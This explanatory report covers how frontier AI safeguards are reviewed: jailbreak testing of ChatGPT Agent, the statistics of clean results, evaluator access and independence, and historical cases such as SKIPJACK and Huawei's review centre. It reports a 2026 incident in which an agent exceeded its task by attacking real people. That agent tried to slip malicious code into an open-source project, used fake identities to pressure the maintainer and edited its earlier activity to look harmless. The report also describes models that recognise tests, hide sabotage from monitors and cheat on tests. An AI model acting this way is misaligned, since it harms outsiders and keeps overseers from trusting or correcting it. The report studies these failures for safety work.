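The test may also be easier than the real task. UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* notes, so the scores indicate what a model could do to a weakly protected network.

For biology, OpenAI also measured how much ChatGPT Agent helps people. Contractors with scientific training, but none in biology, took two 60-minute quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only a search engine and similar resources. For one biological agent, average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

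The study had enough participants to detect a large effect, and the results are good evidence against one, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. OpenAI's margins of error for the first quiz are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15. The quizzes also lasted an hour each, while the threat model concerns someone who keeps coming back for weeks or months.

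### Attacking the safeguards

Three outside groups attacked ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards before release.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | 179 submissions | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities, none of which defeated every layer |
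| UK AISI | Four rounds of attack and repair | 7 universal jailbreaks |

(OpenAI patched the 16 worrying submissions or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.)

FAR.AI found the product more resilient than comparable models, and someone who saw only that result might have thought it nearly secure. UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, none of which a developer would have learned about by commissioning only FAR.AI's shorter test. UK AISI had more time, more inside information and earlier versions of the safeguards, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

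OpenAI also tested the layers one at a time. On its specialists' hardest prompts, the model alone gave a safe answer about 88% of the time. On a separate set of difficult cases, the AI monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an estimate that 2% of attacks would get past both layers, but only if the layers fail independently. An attacker looks for wording that gets past both, so testers have to attack the whole product as well as its parts. FAR.AI warned that the monitors depend heavily on reading the model's reasoning and tool use, and that this dependence could be a single point of failure.

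The institutes did similar work with Anthropic in 2025, and NIST credits the research with concrete security improvements at both companies. UK AISI has since studied a different safeguard, removing dangerous data before training a model. In October 2026 AISI reported that this works well for protein models with public weights, but that the protection may not last if somebody trains the model further. A test of the model as released would miss that weakness.

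### Reporting, repair and retesting

The quality of a report can affect how urgently a developer treats a flaw. CAISI at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. If it had reported them then, OpenAI could reasonably have given them a low priority. CAISI instead sent a working attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in one business day.

Flaws in safeguards need several kinds of repair. Some of UK AISI's reports led to changes in the product's engineering, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to more training for the filters. The usual mistake is to block the reported example without fixing the underlying weakness. A filter trained on seven known jailbreaks will score well on those seven even if it has learned little else, so a retest needs new attacks as well as the old ones.

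By the end of the collaboration, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but these took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing. In the system card it published on 17 July 2025, OpenAI reported that all seven attacks were patched but that further testing of the updated system was still to come. The product therefore seems to have launched before that retest.

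### Deciding what to publish

Publishing an attack in full helps other developers fix the same weakness, but it also helps attackers. OpenAI gives no details of the prompt injection attacks that its testers found, and its public account of the biological safeguards omits parts of a longer internal report. Without these details, readers can count the flaws but can't judge how serious they were.

The conditions of a test are usually safe to publish, and a result means little without them. Readers need to know which version the reviewers tested, how many attempts they made, how long they had, what access they got and who chose the attacks. For example, reviewers could report "no universal jailbreak found" after an afternoon of testing or after three months.

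### The arithmetic of a clean result

A clean result is a review that found no serious weakness. Suppose testers make n attempts to get past a safeguard. Each attempt has the same unknown chance p of success, and the outcome of one doesn't affect another. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run of failures that long would happen only 5% of the time:

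(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't exclude a rate of 1%.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Possible successes per million attempts |
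|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few attempts.)

If people use a product a million times a day and every use is an attack, 300 clean tests can't rule out 10,000 successful attacks a day. Most users aren't attackers, but if one use in 1,000 is an attack, the tests still can't rule out 10 successes a day, which is too many if a single success could help somebody build a weapon.

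The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty prompts tried ten times each make 300 attempts, but if the model reliably refuses a particular prompt, the last nine tries add almost no information. In the extreme case, the testers have only 30 independent attempts, and the bound is about 10%. OpenAI warns of a related problem with its own ability tests. Its statistical method measures how much results vary when the model repeats the same problems, but not all of the variation between problems, so the margins of error can be too narrow, especially when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

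### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on how often a safeguard will fail against more attempts of the kind the testers made. This is useful for accidents and careless misuse, where future requests will look much like past ones. It is less useful against a determined attacker, who sees how the product responds to each attempt and changes the next one.

If each random attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts. Once a universal jailbreak works, whoever found it can reuse it or share it, and the success rate stays high until the developer notices. A clean result from 3,000 random attempts would have given almost no warning of such a jailbreak.

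CAISI's combined attack shows how a review can miss a vulnerability. Testers could have tried either software flaw alone any number of times and failed every time. The attack worked about 50% of the time once the team added a technique from a different field.

Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In November it published a case study of tests on monitors, the systems that watch an AI model for misconduct. How evaluators choose the attack policy (roughly, the rule for when and how the model attacks) can make a monitor look more reliable than it is.

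For attackers who adapt, measuring the effort a break requires is more useful. UK AISI did this informally in its final assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, which described the techniques its team needed and the warnings those techniques set off. A fuller version would give the hours of expert work, the number of queries and how soon the monitoring would have caught an ordinary user. Such figures don't bound the chance of a break, but they let a developer compare its defences with the attackers in the threat model.

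### Time, effort and later changes

Testers can get a clean result by not trying hard enough. An AI agent can do more when it has more computing time, but standard tests cap that time. AISI found in 2026 that raising the caps changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A hostile state that wants to break into one important network can use far more computing time than a tester who has 200 models to test. Reviewers therefore need to raise the cap until the score stops rising, or report that it was still rising when they stopped.

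OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of human testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, of which FAR.AI's 40 hours would be less than 1%. OpenAI nonetheless acknowledges in its system card that people may discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It relies on bans, a bug bounty and rapid repair to limit the damage.

A result also applies only to the version tested. The two Mythos Preview builds had the same name and were a month apart, but only the newer one is known to have completed Cooling Tower. Developers may also add a tool, loosen a filter or give the model more computing time, any of which can invalidate an earlier result, so it makes sense to repeat at least part of the review after each substantial change.

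Even an unchanged model doesn't stay equally safe, because its surroundings change. Strong safeguards on a closed model prevent less harm once attackers can download an equally capable model without them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best models with public weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on its cyber tests. For example, it found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February.

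### The July 2026 test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. Both choices were common practice, intended to show the most a model could do.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

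In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. It proposed a harmful change to an open-source project, then created several fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. The data transfers that alerted the institute's security team went through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

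The institute had given the agents internet access, so none had to break out of its test environment. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive or attack outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

A short review can easily miss this behaviour, because it appeared in only a small number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, a tester who ran the challenge only five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and material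 it had left behind.

Anthropic had a similar problem in its own testing. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

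A review therefore needs its own containment. To see everything a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it tools and a difficult goal, all of which make an accident more likely. In October, AISI (2026) stated that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute no longer gives its cyber tests open internet access by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. It also searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

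Containment makes a test less realistic, because an agent that can't download ordinary tools may fail at something it could do elsewhere. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, it used a program called Petri, in which other AI models simulate all of the agent's surroundings, including the websites and people it deals with. Nothing the agent does reaches the outside world. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Among other things, it created fake identities to deceive developers.

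### Models that recognise tests

Testing a model in a simulated world is safe, but the model may detect the simulation. If it then behaves better than it would elsewhere, the test measures only how it behaves when observed. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 tests, but recognises 270 of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the other 30 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 1% to about 10%. In practice, nobody knows exactly which tests the model recognised.

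In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this problem while investigating the July incident for UK AISI. They took the summary of its own earlier work that Mythos 5 had just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

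After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with 16. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A reviewer who only questions a model can therefore get a clean result from one that will misbehave when it has a task to finish.

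Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took to mean the maintainer was an AI agent, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. The replays can't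 settle this, since either would produce the same low rate of attacks.

More realistic tests help, but a capable agent can find clues in small details. In an experiment that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described in April 2026, an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite countermeasures. An agent may also behave well in a test out of caution. After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, AISI warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success, and that AISI's methods might not catch this.

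Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5 also said that a real person was part of a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspected a test.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems already do much of the work of a review. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent with help from the agent itself. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train AI attackers that search for prompt injections, according to Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI's ChatGPT security*. By August 2026, OpenAI's models were also searching the company's systems for weaknesses and sorting almost all initial security alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* adds that people remain responsible for high-impact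 decisions.

The largest change is how much material a reviewer can cover. After its incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A person spending a minute on each would need about 80 working years to read them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

But an earlier scan that had looked thorough missed an incident. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August only because they were gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

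AI reviewers may also share the weaknesses of the models they review. If both accept the same bad argument that a target is simulated, the reviewer will approve the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed misconduct by Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A reviewer that reads only a model's final output can miss sabotage planned in the model's private reasoning. The AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview reasoned privately about sabotage and continued it, the model presented the work as harmless, compared with 5 to 8% for two earlier Claude models.

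Using a model from another developer, or checking a random sample by hand, reduces the risk of shared blind spots. A reviewer can also plant known flaws and count how many the AI finds. If it finds 90 of 100, a clean result from it is stronger evidence than one from an untested system, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Every model that UK AISI checked tried to cheat on its tests, so when an AI reviewer reports that it has found or repaired a flaw, people also need to confirm that it has.

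Automation can lower the 3/n bound from 1% to 0.001%, because a team that could make 300 attempts by hand may be able to run 300,000 automatically, provided the attempts are genuinely different. AI attackers that learn from each response also imitate a real opponent more closely than a fixed list of prompts does. However, real opponents can use the same methods and keep trying for as long as they like after release.

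## Who takes part and what each may see

UK AISI got much further than FAR.AI against ChatGPT Agent, perhaps partly because OpenAI had shown it more. Developers who give that kind of access set conditions on what a reviewer may look at, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. These conditions matter because each participant in a review knows something the others don't and wants something from the result.

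### What each participant brings

A developer knows how it built the product, where its engineers took shortcuts and what problems private testing found. But it also wants to release on time, keep its methods from rivals and avoid bad publicity. It can distort a review without hiding anything, for example by agreeing only to a narrow scope, or by handing over the product so late that only a very serious flaw would delay the launch. Its engineers can also leave gaps in the review unintentionally, because they tend to look for the failures they designed against.

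Security agencies such as the NSA can compare a threat model with real attackers because they know what hostile states can do, partly from breaking into foreign systems themselves. But an agency can use a flaw for spying until someone repairs it, which gives the agency a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. Outsiders have suspected the NSA of mixed motives since it took part in designing the DES cipher in the 1970s. An agency may also classify a finding so highly that the engineers who could fix the flaw never see the finding.

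Civilian testing bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI examine models from several competing developers, so they can tell whether a weakness is limited to one company's models. They depend on developers for access and on politicians for money, and either dependence could lead them to soften a report. CAISI's position is especially insecure. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), it has no permanent legal standing, and its appointed director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. Many people who know how to test these models learned at companies that build them, so a rule against such ties would exclude much of the expertise.

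Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in test methods, and they can publish criticism that an official might have to clear with a minister. But they have little to report without access, which gives them a reason not to offend the companies that grant it. They also have a reason to find something alarming, because alarming findings attract attention and donations. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from assessing Anthropic.

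Academic researchers have deep knowledge of a narrow subject and can spend a year on a problem that a commercial tester must leave after a week. But universities reward novelty, so a cryptographer gains more from inventing an attack than from checking that a default password was changed, even though attackers may be more likely to get in through the password. Academics also need to publish, which makes secrecy agreements unattractive to them.

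Operators of critical systems, such as hospitals, banks and power companies, know how people install and use a product. A developer may not realise that its software runs beside a 20-year-old controller that nobody can switch off for repairs. Operators want uninterrupted service and low costs, so they may play down a flaw in equipment they have already bought. They may also want early access to a new model for commercial reasons. The executive order of June 2026 provides for trusted partners but sets no public criteria for choosing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether a bank got early access because its systems matter or because it has good connections.

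### Levels of access

Access ranges from what any customer has to what an employee has.

| Level | Weaknesses it can reveal | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Using the product | Flaws that an ordinary attacker could find | The product's existence, abilities and launch date |
| Using it without safeguards | What the technology can do once its protections fail | Dangerous outputs, or a login that lets a thief produce them |
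| Seeing internal records | Past failures, poor monitoring, worrying test results that the developer kept private | Trade secrets and flaws awaiting repair |
| Seeing the design or model weights | Structural flaws, hidden functions, what a thief could do with a copy | The technology itself |
| Working inside the company | Differences between written policy and daily practice | Business plans and what staff say in confidence |

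A reviewer who can only use the product is in the same position as most attackers, so anything the reviewer finds is a real danger. Removing an AI model's safeguards makes a failed test easier to interpret, because the safeguards can't have caused the failure. The nearest equivalent for a chip is a prototype with its debugging connections left open.

Reviewers can learn from internal records what went wrong before they arrived. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR read five passages that the public version omits and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But the developer produces this kind of evidence, so if its monitors missed an incident, there will be no record of it.

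A reviewer who has a model's weights can train the model further, study its internal workings and imitate a thief, who could remove any safeguard. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said in October 2026 that repeating somebody else's test may also require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that an agent's performance also depends on the software around the model, and that good software can let a weaker model beat a stronger one. A reviewer who has only the weights could therefore underestimate what the finished product can do.

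Evaluators who work inside a company can find out which questions to ask. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them, and speak directly to employees. Working inside the company doesn't automatically give them the other kinds of access. They may have no right to examine a model's weights, for example. Similarly, someone can read a cipher's full design without handling the device that contains it.

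Attackers also target reviewers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce the risk by having reviewers work on its premises with its equipment, as OpenAI does, but then it also controls the tools they use.

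### Five cryptographers and SKIPJACK

In April 1993 the US government proposed to build strong encryption into telephones and other devices while keeping a way for police to listen. Each device would contain a chip with SKIPJACK, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed. Each chip would have its own key, split into two components held by separate escrow agents, organisations that hold something on behalf of others. At the start of a call the chip would send a law enforcement access field (LEAF) containing its identification number and the key to that call, which it had encrypted with its own key. Police with legal authority could read the number, use it to get the two components from the escrow agents, and combine them to decrypt the call.

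Only the government had examined the cipher, so NIST invited 11 outside experts to study it. They had to obtain security clearances and report publicly without revealing the design. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes the reviewers' very deep access to the SKIPJACK cipher. At a three-day meeting in June, the cipher's designer explained every feature and the reasons for it, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how the agency had tried to break the cipher. Denning then ran tests at the NSA, whose staff helped with the programming. Kent compared SKIPJACK with ciphers that protect classified data. The group met for three more days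 in July and reported on July 28.

An attacker could try every possible key. SKIPJACK's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, the standard cipher of the time, so SKIPJACK had 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many keys. The panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. At that rate, the cost of breaking SKIPJACK this way would fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES after 24 halvings, or 36 years. The panel also saw no significant risk of an attack much faster than trying every key, and concluded that the cipher would stay strong even if its design became public.

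Anyone who knew the key lengths could check the figure of 36 years, but only the government and the panel could check the judgement about shortcuts, and much of the evidence for it came from the NSA. Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher, and added several tests of their own. In those tests they found no statistical patterns in the output, no weak keys, and no opening to differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small changes in a message alter the encrypted version. One reviewer, Maher, also had a commercial connection to the product, because he was working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip.

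In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the LEAF. A receiving device would decrypt a call only if the LEAF had a valid checksum, but the checksum was only 16 bits long. A user could feed random LEAFs to a device until one passed, which would take about 65,000 tries on average. The call would then have SKIPJACK's full protection, and the police would recover nothing useful.

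Blaze needed a device to experiment on but didn't need to know how the cipher worked, while the five reviewers had the whole design. His attack doesn't contradict their verdict, which concerned the cipher alone. They had warned that security depended on the entire system, and had left the rest for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. One of their reasons for keeping the cipher secret was that disclosure would let people build devices without a working LEAF, but Blaze achieved much the same thing with a genuine device. NSA staff had described the LEAF to the reviewers in June, which gave them the access they needed to look for this flaw, but they had not yet assessed that part of the system when they gave the government their favourable report.

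### The Huawei centre

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in British telecoms networks. British officials worried that China might use it for spying or sabotage, and Huawei paid for a centre where staff with British security clearances examined its products. The centre, HCSEC, was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to Huawei's British company, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, chaired HCSEC's oversight board, which also had members from Huawei. Much of the equipment was already in use, so the case is better evidence about access and independence than about early review.

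The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had done its part in assuring the government that the risks to national security had been sufficiently reduced. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, published in 2018, the board could give "only limited assurance" of this. It still thought that the centre had done the technical work the NCSC required, but it limited its assurance because that work had uncovered problems in how Huawei made its products.

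The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Network equipment runs a different form of the program, built from that code. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre could not reliably confirm that the installed program came from the code its staff had read. Something harmful could therefore have entered the product after the stage the reviewers could see.

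In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. Skadden (2019), a law firm that summarised the report, notes that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Fixing individual flaws would not have been enough, because a company that builds software badly is likely to introduce new ones in the next version. The board wanted sustained evidence of better engineering. According to extracts in *Huawei cyber vulnerabilities*, an online forum thread, it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its improvement plan. Its long-term assurance was therefore limited too.

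Huawei's chairman, Guo Ping, drew a very different conclusion, saying the report confirmed that the company's technology had no backdoors, or deliberate hidden entrances (Huawei, 2019). That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The board did not blame the Chinese state for the defects it found, but this doesn't prove that no backdoor exists, and a centre that can't match the source code to the installed program would struggle to prove it. A spy could also use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

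The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, which covers the board's sixth report. The HCSEC Oversight Board said in 2019 that it had no direct standing in Huawei's wider corporate strategy or interests outside Britain, and could comment on them only where they affected the centre's assurance. Most of the engineering that worried the board took place in China.

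### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta was not included, although SecureWorld wrote that the agreements covered every major American frontier developer. Hale (2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*) reported in late June that the White House was still urging Meta to join.

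Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST expects the work to lead to voluntary product improvements and to inform officials about international competition in AI. The second aim has little to do with finding flaws. NIST's announcement mentions models with reduced safeguards, but not weights, training records or interviews with staff. It sets out no right for CAISI to publish its results or for developers to edit them. It gives the number of evaluations CAISI has completed, but not how many found anything serious.

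Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that volunteering lets companies signal responsibility and stimulate demand in a security market driven by fear. If he is right, a developer may not mind an official finding that its model is dangerous, especially if it also sells the defence. That would bias a review towards overstating the danger, whereas the usual worry is that companies will hide flaws.

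### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and brought six METR employees into its offices, where they use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or commercial rivals. METR can look at that information and publish reasoned conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it also decides whether a particular passage falls into one.

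These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

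The loss is more serious because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can more easily take an evaluator's word for a clear measurement than for a judgement on ambiguous material. Still, METR used its freedom to disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Publishing that disagreement is useful even without all the evidence, because it shows other people where to press the company. METR's criticism can also lead the company to change its text. After a review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public risk report along the lines the two had discussed.

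OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November gives its four groups much less. METR is to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes it. The other two groups have published their terms in more detail.

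Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's private tests of model behaviour. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish results about it. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can report which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. An unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can also hear disputes, so Transluce can take complaints to people other than the staff it is assessing.

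Apollo Research planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert human control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also means Apollo can't use an employee's account when OpenAI won't confirm it and no other evidence exists. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

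Critics object most to the limits on assessors' contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to speak on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

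By 4 December Apollo was complaining publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result. The right to describe restrictions worked as intended, since outsiders learned of the problem while the pilot was still under way, but it didn't get Apollo any more access.

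### Four tests of independence

It is more useful to ask who pays for a review, who chooses the reviewers, who can edit the report, and who sets the standard than to ask whether the reviewer is independent. People often use "independent" to mean only that the reviewer is a separate organisation.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewers | Who can edit the report | Who sets the standard |
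|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPJACK panel | The government supplied computers and support staff | NIST | The panel wrote it, but secrecy rules kept the design out | The panel chose its own tests |
| Huawei centre | Huawei | Huawei employed them, and the government cleared them | A government-led board issued the conclusions | The NCSC |
| CAISI | US government | US government | No published terms | CAISI, under the commerce secretary |
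| METR at Anthropic | METR raises its own money; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Anthropic chose METR | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | METR, without a common standard |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves each person | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Transluce, within access that OpenAI grants |

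The Huawei centre fails the payment test because Huawei paid its bills, yet its findings were the most damaging in the table. Huawei could neither rewrite the board's conclusions nor lower the NCSC's requirements. Payment alone is therefore a poor guide to a reviewer's independence. It matters more when the payer can also choose a friendlier reviewer next year.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has that weakness. Accenture is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it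 could lose a client and strain relations with a major supplier if it wrote a harsh report. METR, which says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, is less exposed to such pressure.

A government body can pass all four tests in relation to the developer and still lack independence from its own government. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after a dispute over autonomous weapons. If CAISI criticised an Anthropic model, some readers would wonder whether politics had played a part, and the removal of Burns makes that suspicion harder to dismiss.

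Nobody has settled who should set the standard for embedded evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. They include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for security flaws, but the company under assessment shouldn't be the only one to write the rules. Transluce will document its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access.

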